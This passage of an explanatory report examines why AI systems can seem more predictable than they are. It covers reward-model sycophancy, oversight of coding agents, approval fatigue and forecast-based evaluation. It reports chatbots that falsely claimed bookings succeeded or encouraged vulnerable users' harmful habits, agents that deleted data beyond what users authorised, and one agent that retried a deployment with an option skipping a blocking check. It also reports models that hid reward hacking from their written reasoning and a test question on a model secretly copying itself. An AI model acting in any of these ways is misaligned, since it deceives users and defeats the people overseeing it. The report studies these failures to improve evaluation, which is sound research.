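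The researchers also had the reward model score answers to 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer won 45% of the time. These results are close to a worst case, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Paid raters who didn't hold the misconceptions mostly preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

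A newer analysis suggests that the bias depends heavily on whose ratings a developer uses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where agreeing was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
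|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, and there agreeing was harmless or even useful. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's visitors still strongly preferred agreement, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement. The type of rater may not explain the whole difference, because the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

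### When the user is the rater

Companies can also train a model on users' own ratings of its answers, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are free and come from the people the product is meant to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the risks with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly had a small chatbot talk to users played by other language models, collected the users' votes and retrained the chatbot on them.

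In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. After training, it often said the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This behaviour closely resembles that of the installation agent that learned to hide its error messages, except that here it emerged in a language model with ordinary safety training.

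In another scenario, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but as few as 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them and encouraged only them. The other 98% could predict its behaviour correctly and would have had good reason to call it safe. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and an average of everyone's ratings would hide the problem almost completely.

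The remedies didn't work well. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from making them, which is harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

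These results show what a fairly simple training method can lead a model to do when some users reward bad behaviour. They can't show how often real products behave this way, because the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble and used language models to play all the users. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, which accepts that training on user feedback has caused such problems in real products. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

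User votes and paid annotation reward different behaviour, mainly because of what the model knows about the person judging it. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will compare its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But it can learn a lot about a user from the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. (Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal information about themselves too.)

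Users also have more at stake than annotators, so someone who has just described a quarrel may want to hear that they were right. Users often vote before they know the outcome, so a traveller may give a thumbs-up for a booking that doesn't exist. A company can give annotators instructions, reference material and a bonus for accuracy, but users who vote for free get none of these.

Paid annotators aren't always better judges than users, though. They may have three minutes to check an unfamiliar subject, while users know their own circumstances and will eventually find out whether the advice worked. Users could therefore give better evidence, provided developers ask for their ratings after failures as well as before them.

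### Biases in current reward models

Developers have known about many of these problems for years and have tried to correct them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well these corrections have worked, using four recent open reward models and an older one, DeBERTa.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers took questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest. They added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the model now scored the answer that agreed with the suggestion highest.

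| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The newer models distinguish between users who are right and users who are wrong, which DeBERTa hardly does. But even the best of them switched to a wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions it had just answered correctly. Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped a leading benchmark for reward models at the time, did so on almost a third. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy (2026)* found a similar problem with questions that contained a misconception. For each question, it compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on a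 significant share of the questions.

Attempts to fix the bias towards long answers have sometimes gone too far. Fein and colleagues tested how often models preferred the right answer to a school maths problem over a wrong one, using short and long versions of the right answer. DeBERTa preferred the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, preferred it less often when it was long, so they sometimes chose a wrong answer over a long correct one.

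The bias against admitting uncertainty is probably the most relevant to predictability. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a warning. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were better at judging a model's answers when its wording matched its internal confidence. A developer who trained a language model with these reward models would discourage warnings that help users foresee mistakes.

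Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases with little compute. To correct the bias against uncertainty, they calculated the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that component before the model produced its score. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer but preferred hedged answers on those they got wrong. A similar correction worked for length, and neither correction noticeably reduced accuracy on a general benchmark. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because making the models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems.

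*Reward Bias Substitution (2026)* argues that when developers correct one bias, training shifts towards others. It cites an experiment in which a model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also became worse on the other. Similarly, if a carmaker stopped its designers from earning high ratings with a calm voice, they might turn to a calmer display.

People's ratings of the finished model may not reveal the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. The sycophantic models would therefore have scored higher on a trust questionnaire, even though they were more likely to leave a user's mistake uncorrected.

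### From correctness to predictability

None of the studies described here trained a model on ratings of predictability. Their raters judged whether answers were correct, which answer was more helpful, or whether they themselves were satisfied. The idea that training on perceived predictability would widen the prediction gap is therefore an inference from studies of other kinds of ratings.

There are good reasons to think the inference holds when raters can't check what the system does. People rating how predictable a model is have to rely on much the same evidence as people rating its answers, including its tone, consistency and how well it explains itself. Chen and colleagues found that explanations people considered more plausible were hardly better at helping them predict a model's next answer. If raters rewarded a model for making them feel they understood it, the model would probably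 learn to produce plausible explanations.

But ratings of predictability could have a different effect. A model that doesn't know the answer can earn high ratings for correctness only by bluffing. It can often be rated more predictable, though, if it behaves more regularly, for example by always asking before it deletes a file. That would make it easier to forecast and also make it feel more predictable. A model that learned to agree with its users might become easier to forecast too, but that would not make it safer.

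An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some idea of what training on a desirable-sounding quality might do. They had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement anyway, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained one copy of a small model with an AI judge that followed these instructions, and another copy with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value.

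For all 20 values, the model trained to show the value showed inappropriate agreement more often than its counterpart. The average difference was about 3 percentage points after 1,000 training steps (39.9% versus 36.9%), up from 0.3 points after ten steps, and was still growing. But the researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. When they tried 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

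Predictability could fall into either group, and which one may depend largely on how the instructions define it. Defining it as "the user always feels sure what will happen next" rewards reassurance, whereas defining it as "the user correctly foresaw what happened next" requires someone to check. Researchers could test the inference directly by training one copy of a model on each definition and measuring the prediction gap for both.

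## How people rate and supervise deployed AI agents

Raters can see a chatbot's whole answer, even if they miss errors in it, but an AI agent does much of its work out of sight. It reads files, runs commands and changes things on other computers, then reports back. How predictable the agent seems depends partly on how much of that work people look at.

### The summary, the log and the database

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from its database. In its closing message, the agent says that it removed 1,200 duplicates, checked the result and left everything in order. Its log shows that it also deleted 60 accounts with no recent orders, which nobody had asked it to delete.

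| What the rater sees | What it reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 1,200 duplicates are gone | The 60 deleted accounts |
| Trajectory | The command that deleted them | Whether anyone needed them, and what happened after the log ended |
| Final database | 60 missing accounts, if the rater has an earlier copy | How the agent got access, and anything it read without changing |

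A rater who sees only the summary will probably give the agent full marks. A rater who sees the trajectory has the evidence but still has to find it. The deletion may be one line among several hundred, and the command may be only "delete accounts with no order since 2023", which doesn't show that some of those customers are owed refunds. A spot check of a few deleted records could easily find only duplicates.

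Someone looking at the final database can detect the loss only by comparing it with an earlier copy. A rater who only checks that the duplicates are gone will pass the result. The database will also look the same whether the agent used its own password or an administrator's password that it came across.

These views can also make good work look bad. If the manager had told the agent in an earlier conversation to close dormant accounts, a rater who saw only this log would unfairly mark the agent down.

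The choice of view also affects measured predictability. Suppose the manager predicted that the agent would delete only the duplicates. The prediction was wrong, but an evaluator who scores it against the summary will count it as right, because the summary omits what the manager failed to predict. The measured prediction gap will then be smaller than the real one.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes real incidents of this type with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, without knowing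 whose it was. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, because the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised. A closing message such as "old branches deleted" would have been accurate and sounded like success.

Software developers already review code before they use it, but code review doesn't cover everything an agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, notes that when an agent runs a command or reads a secret, such as an access key, the action may never appear in a code change.

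### When plans and permission requests give control

An agent can seem predictable by announcing a plan, asking permission, working in small steps or finishing with a calm summary. All of these can help people control it, but they can also reassure people without giving them more control.

A plan helps if it is specific enough that the agent's actions could contradict it. A manager can check "I will delete the 1,200 rows listed in this file", because deleting any other row would break the plan, whereas "I will tidy the customer table" fits almost any outcome. The agent also has to be held to its plan, for example by a limit on which records it can change. Even a good plan leaves many decisions to the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to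 do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who approved "clean up old branches" as a plan would have unknowingly approved deleting the shared branches.

Permission requests work best when the agent stops before a step that is hard to undo and says what the step will affect. Asking "Delete 60 accounts that are not duplicates?" would probably have saved the accounts. But if the agent asks before every command, that request may look just like the forty before it. The agent also has to obey a refusal. In another incident Anthropic describes, an automatic check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

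When an agent works in small steps, people can inspect each result and undo it if necessary. Programmers can often undo changes because version control keeps earlier copies of their files. But an agent could list accounts, sort them by date, select the oldest and delete them, and only the deletion would look risky. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that complex sequences of actions are hard to assess because each action may look benign by itself. Small steps also mean more permission requests if the agent asks before each one, which makes it harder to give each request proper attention.

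An agent's summary comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it can limit the damage. If the agent writes "I also removed 60 inactive accounts, and this command restores them", the manager knows where to look. A summary that lists only successes gives the manager a reason not to open the log. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give lower scores to admissions of uncertainty, so training on ratings could easily favour the less useful summary.

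### How often people approve without looking

By default, Claude Code requires users' approval before running commands or modifying files. According to Anthropic, users accept 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to them, which the company calls approval fatigue.

The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Suppose two users each get 100 requests, seven of them bad. If one refuses exactly those seven and the other refuses seven at random, both have accepted 93%, but the second user will, on average, stop fewer than one of the bad requests. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many bad requests each user accepted.

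Users can also turn the requests off. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of a study by Anthropic, describes how this changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reports, and this rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.)

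Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That could be sensible, since it saves their attention for moments that need it. But interruptions would probably rise even if people were no more watchful, because users who have turned approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action in advance and have to interrupt instead. The figures also don't show whether anyone was watching in the other 91% of turns.

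The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged almost five a day. People who had a bad experience with the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

The average number of times Anthropic's employees intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could mean that the agent needed less help or that the employees were checking less. Anthropic also argues that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate measures ability but not how often the agent deletes something it shouldn't along the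 way, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether people trust agents too little.

Careful supervision also takes a lot of reading. Anthropic found that each instruction leads to about ten actions on average, sometimes over 100, and about 2,400 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take ten minutes. Experts, who are best able to check the agent's work, also have more of it to check. They typically get 12 actions and 3,200 words per instruction, while novices get five actions and 600 words.

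Researchers outside the AI companies have only begun to study what people do with permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on these requests, found no earlier work on how developers understand and decide on individual ones. It cites an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. What they did also differed from what they said they intended to do.

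Inattention to permission requests may matter less if people control the agent in other ways. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the work, and keep checking as the work proceeds. Approving every request is safe if the agent can access only a spare copy of the database but not if it can access the real one, and the approval rate is the same in both cases.

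### When testers thought something was off

Human impressions can also be less favourable than the metrics, and more accurate. The clearest example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. OpenAI had to decide what to do when good ratings conflicted with a tester's unease. GPT-4o was answering people in ChatGPT rather than working as an agent, but the same decision arises with agents.

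OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company initially thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

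Before its release, the update generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, but some expert testers, whose job was to spend time with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

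The experts probably did better than the users partly because their opinion was independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' votes, then tested it on other users' votes, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please voters would likely pass. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had trained it to avoid making expert testers uneasy. The experts also knew the company's written guidelines for model behaviour and had used earlier versions of the model, so they were better placed to notice a change.

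This is only one case, and the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, being right about this one is weak evidence that their unease predicts problems. Still, they gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely when its measurements did not. The company has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when the metrics look good.

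### What happens when training penalises written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives raters another source of evidence. In the database example, the reasoning might include "these accounts look inactive, so I will remove them too". A rater who reads that learns about the deletion and the mistake behind it. But training can make a model leave out that sentence and still delete the accounts.

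In October 2026, Google gave an accident of this kind as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

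*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant.

The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, not the number of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by 26%, in line with the suspicious features. Shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to about 801. On these assumptions, the model mostly learned to say less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. An evaluator who searched the reasoning for suspicious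 words would have thought the problem had more than halved when it was growing. Someone who read the reasoning carefully could still have found nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

The comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in talk. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since the model might have taken more of them anyway as it learned what scored well.

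Like Google, Anthropic has had such an accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning, or chains of thought, to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This exposure didn't necessarily teach the models to hide anything, because that depends on what the reward function penalised.

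Developers who accidentally grade a model's chain of thought during training can have trouble finding out afterwards whether this did any harm. When OpenAI reported on one of its own accidents, an unchanged score for how easily monitors could understand the model's reasoning seemed reassuring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains how the score could miss a serious problem. Suppose a faulty grader scores 1.5% of trajectories, and the model reveals a bad goal in 0.1% of those. If the grader penalises this each time, the model may learn to stop revealing the goal and otherwise reason as before. Only about 15 trajectories in a million would be involved, so the average score would hardly change. (The review gives 150 in a million, but the correct figure is 15, which strengthens its argument.) OpenAI may already have ruled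 this out by reading enough of the trajectories, as the review acknowledges.

### Asking a model how it would behave

Evaluators sometimes assess a model's safety with a questionnaire. They describe a situation, usually offer a few possible actions, and score the model's answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that these answers don't show how an agent built on the same model will behave.

One example question tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it has an opportunity to copy itself secretly, then asks whether it will. A real agent in that position would instead see things like colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new version and a folder of deployment files. Nobody would point out that it had a moral choice to make or list the options.

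An agent can also do far more than pick an answer, and it reacts to the results of its actions over many steps. The software around the model gives it a memory and prompts it to plan, which may change how it makes decisions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They think much of today's alignment training has the same weakness, because it compares short written responses and relies on the effects carrying over to agents.

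Some of their evidence is less relevant. For example, they cite models that answer more questions correctly with tools, which shows what agents can do rather than what they tend to do. They also concede that their case is preliminary and the question still open. Questionnaire answers might still predict agents' behaviour well enough to reject the worst models. A model that says it would copy itself deserves a closer look, though a model may deny this simply because it recognised the right answer.

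An agent's announced plan, like a questionnaire answer, describes its future behaviour. The plan should be a better guide because the agent makes it in the real situation, with access to the real files, and anyone with the log can compare it with what the agent did.

### AI graders instead of human raters

Because people can't read everything that agents do, developers also use other models as graders. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) tested how well graders detect reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. The best grader for reward hacking had an AUROC of 0.96, and the best for sandbagging had 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a grader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad run than to a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. When set to wrongly flag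 5% of good runs, the best graders caught 80% to 90% of bad ones.

Those are strong results, but a grader at these settings could still raise many false alarms. If one run in 100 is bad, a grader that reads 10,000 runs will catch about 85 of the 100 bad ones and flag 495 good ones. Only about one alarm in seven will be right, and the people checking them may get tired of them, just as users get tired of permission requests.

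Anthropic's automatic approver for Claude Code deals with this in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter has blocked. Anthropic gives the error rates:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
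| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 overeager actions in the set, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out anything everybody missed. The set also can't show whether the approver is better than people, because people's objections helped decide what went into it. Anthropic says the approver is a clear improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully.

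In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the approver took this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The word "clean-up" might cause the same trouble in the database example. A grader can find the 60 deleted accounts in the log but can't always tell from it what the manager wanted.

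Anthropic's AI approver sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. When the developers also showed it the agent's messages and command results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. They had worried that an agent's messages might lead the approver to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had already agreed. Calm explanations may therefore mislead AI graders as well as people.

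METR, by contrast, found that access to an agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging. These results are compatible because the graders were checking for different things. A deliberate failure may look like an ordinary one until someone reads the agent's reasoning, while a command to delete shared branches looks dangerous regardless of the reasoning. An accident like Google's would therefore do more harm to a grader that looks for sandbagging than to one that checks commands.

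AI graders can also judge whether an agent succeeded, but like people, they have trouble seeing what happened afterwards. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, a model judged from the transcripts whether users had got what they wanted. It rated 91% to 92% of sessions at least partly successful when the user seemed to have at least intermediate expertise. Only 28% to 33% of these sessions reached "verified success", which required full success and firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Much of the difference comes from the stricter standard, but it also shows how much a success rate depends on what the grader accepts as evidence. The stricter measure still depends partly on the user's impression. People in management jobs had a slightly higher rate than software engineers, which Anthropic suspects is partly because managers are more likely to say when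 they are satisfied. In the database example, the job could have counted as a verified success if a manager had read only the summary and replied "Perfect, thanks".

AI graders have an obvious advantage over people in reading thousands of logs, because people won't read that many. They are a less convincing replacement for people in judging what a user meant or whether the work turned out to be useful. The METR figures are also more than a year old. Newer models may be better graders, but the agents they grade have also become more capable.

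### How far the driving evidence carries over

Approving an agent's requests is much like clearing a car's attention reminders. Tesla drivers in the IIHS experiment learned to satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel, and Claude Code users can satisfy a permission request with a keypress. In both cases, the system records a small movement that people can make without thinking. The evidence about drivers is stronger because researchers filmed where they looked and what they did with their hands, while the usage figures for agents are mostly counts of clicks and interruptions.

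Expectation mismatch probably carries over to supervising agents too. In Gothenburg, drivers watched the garbage bag approach and waited for the car to steer around it. Similarly, a manager could read the command that deletes the 60 accounts and let it run, assuming the agent had checked for refunds. Making the manager look at the command wouldn't correct that assumption.

The findings about reaction times are less relevant, because the Gothenburg drivers had about three seconds to act, while an agent that asks for permission can wait for days. Lack of time therefore doesn't explain why people approve any single action without looking, although the number of decisions may wear them down. Users who turn approvals off may have even less time than the drivers, since a computer can delete thousands of records before anyone finishes reading the command.

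An agent's mistakes are also harder to see than a car's. A driver can see the truck ahead without the car's help, but an agent's user may learn about the deleted accounts only if the agent mentions them. Appearance therefore affects perceived predictability more for an agent than for a car. Feedback is also slower. A driver usually notices within seconds that the car has missed a bend, but the company may not notice a missing account until the customer calls.

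Agents have some advantages over cars. Their logs can record every command, and people can often restore deleted files, whereas nobody can undo a crash. An agent can also work on a copy of the data until someone checks the result. These protections depend on the task, and they don't help much once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

Experience seems to affect supervision in both settings, but the studies measured different things. The Tesla drivers looked away from the road more around alerts as the weeks passed. Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more, and there is no record of where they were looking. An agent's work also varies more than a car's, so past success is weaker evidence of how it will do on the next task. A hundred well-written programs, for example, are weak evidence of what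 the agent will do with a customer database.

Agents' failures are also harder to count than car crashes. A serious crash usually leaves a wreck, and often a police report or an insurance claim. If an agent deletes something and no user notices, nobody will report it.

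## Measures that are harder to satisfy by appearance

An evaluator can test whether people understand an agent by asking them what it will do, letting it act and checking their answers. Counting reports of the agent's mistakes won't show this if nobody reports them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. They care less about whether someone can explain the failure afterwards than about whether anyone could have anticipated it. Forecasters can turn out to be wrong because, unlike people explaining a failure in hindsight, they don't yet know what will happen.

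### Turning the feeling into a forecast

A forecast test could work like this:

1. People get to know the system as its users would, for example by driving the car for a week or reading 30 of the agent's logs.
2. The evaluator describes a new case and lists the actions the system might take, including harmful ones and "something else".
3. Each person states a probability for every action, and the probabilities add up to 100%.
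4. The system acts, and the evaluator establishes what it did from sensor data, logs or the state of the database, not from the system's own summary.
5. The evaluator scores the forecasts, separately for routine and unusual cases.

The evaluator should sort cases into routine and unusual before seeing any results, since it is tempting to call a case unusual because people got it wrong. Listing harmful actions reminds people of possibilities they might never consider in ordinary use, so their forecasts may be better than their everyday expectations.

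The usual penalty for a wrong forecast is the Brier score. For one case with K possible actions, it is

$$B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - o_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the person gave to action $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 for the action the system took and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who was certain of a wrong action scores 2.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 70% chance that the car will brake in time for a stopped truck, a 20% chance that it will brake too late and a 10% chance that it won't brake at all. If it brakes in time, the driver's score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.14. If it doesn't brake, the score is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.9², or 1.34. A driver who has no idea and gives each action a one-in-three chance scores 0.67 whatever happens.

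A yes-or-no forecast can be scored by squaring the error on one of the two outcomes. People then get the best average score by giving the probability they believe. If something happens 70% of the time, saying "70%" gives an average squared error of 0.21, and exaggerating to "100%" raises it to 0.30.

In an invented example of 200 cases, people said they were 90% sure of every forecast, and the evaluator marked each one right or wrong. The penalty was 0.1², or 0.01, for a right forecast and 0.9², or 0.81, for a wrong one.

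| Cases | Right | Confidence | Accuracy | Prediction gap | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 routine | 171 | 90% | 95% | −5 points | 0.05 |
| 20 unusual | 8 | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 0.49 |
| All 200 | 179 | 90% | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 0.09 |

Overall, these people look almost perfectly calibrated because they were slightly too cautious on routine cases and badly overconfident on unusual ones. The two errors nearly cancel out, since routine cases are nine times as common. On the unusual cases, they would have done better by saying "50%" every time, which scores 0.25. With only 20 unusual cases, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The gap between their confidence and accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 26 to 71 points, and even 26 points would be a serious problem.

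The prediction gap isn't enough by itself. Someone who gives a system a 60% chance of success every time, when it succeeds 60% of the time, has no gap but can't tell which cases it will get right. The students who watched an AI land a spacecraft came close to this, with a gap of about 3 points and forecasts hardly better than guessing. An evaluator can detect the problem by comparing people's Brier score with the score they would get by always forecasting the system's average success rate.

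Safety needs to be measured separately. A second team could count the harmful outcomes in the same 200 runs and grade their severity, without seeing the forecasts or the system's own account of its work. The evaluator would then publish the gap and the harm side by side rather than averaging them.

### How the test can fail

A developer who wanted a good forecasting score could build an agent that does nothing. Everyone would soon predict it perfectly. They would also predict an agent that deletes the backups every time. The table compares these two with an ordinary agent, again with invented numbers:

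| Agent | Prediction gap | Brier score | Harmful outcomes per 100 tasks | Tasks completed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the task, then deletes the backups | 0 points | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Usually does the task well | 5 points | 0.10 | 1 | 92 |

The agent most people would want has the worst forecasting scores. Counting harm rules out the agent that deletes backups, but the idle agent still looks ideal unless the evaluation also counts completed work.

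A developer can cheat more subtly by choosing easy cases. If the people in the example had faced 198 routine cases and two unusual ones, they would have been right about 94% of the time and looked underconfident. With 100 of each, they would have been right about 68% of the time and looked overconfident by more than 22 points. Since the people and the system are the same in both tests, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends mainly on which cases are chosen. Somebody other than the developer should choose them, preferably from records of real use, and publish the results for each type.

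A developer can also close the gap by lowering people's confidence without changing the system. This helps if a car warns drivers about roadworks and their confidence there falls from 90% to 40%, because they now know when to watch more closely. It is useless if the car warns so often that drivers say "40%" everywhere. They would then underestimate the car by 55 points on routine cases, and scoring those cases separately would reveal this.

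A system that behaves differently during tests is harder to deal with, because people may forecast its test behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what it does afterwards. Evaluators can hide some signs of a test by using real tasks and copies of real files. They can also collect forecasts during ordinary use and compare the scores with those from the test. A close match suggests that the test scores hold for common behaviour, but a system that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could still score well in both settings.

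People in a forecasting test may not behave like ordinary users. Buçinca and colleagues suspected from their experiment with meals that forecasting forces people to study evidence they might otherwise skip. A good forecasting score therefore shows that people can predict the system when they try, but evaluators still need to check whether they make that effort at work.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

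An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The rate could still be just below 1%, and an agent that handled 10,000 tasks a day at that rate would fail nearly 100 times a day.

As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate consistent with *n* clean trials is 3/*n*. Lowering this limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure among the original 300 would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so running the same easy task 300 times shows very little about other tasks.

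Forecasts don't get around this limit, because failures are rare and a driver who always expects success will nearly always be right. Evaluators have to stage a failure, as the researchers in Gothenburg did with a garbage bag. Staging shows how many people would foresee the failure, but evaluators need records of real use to learn how often it happens.

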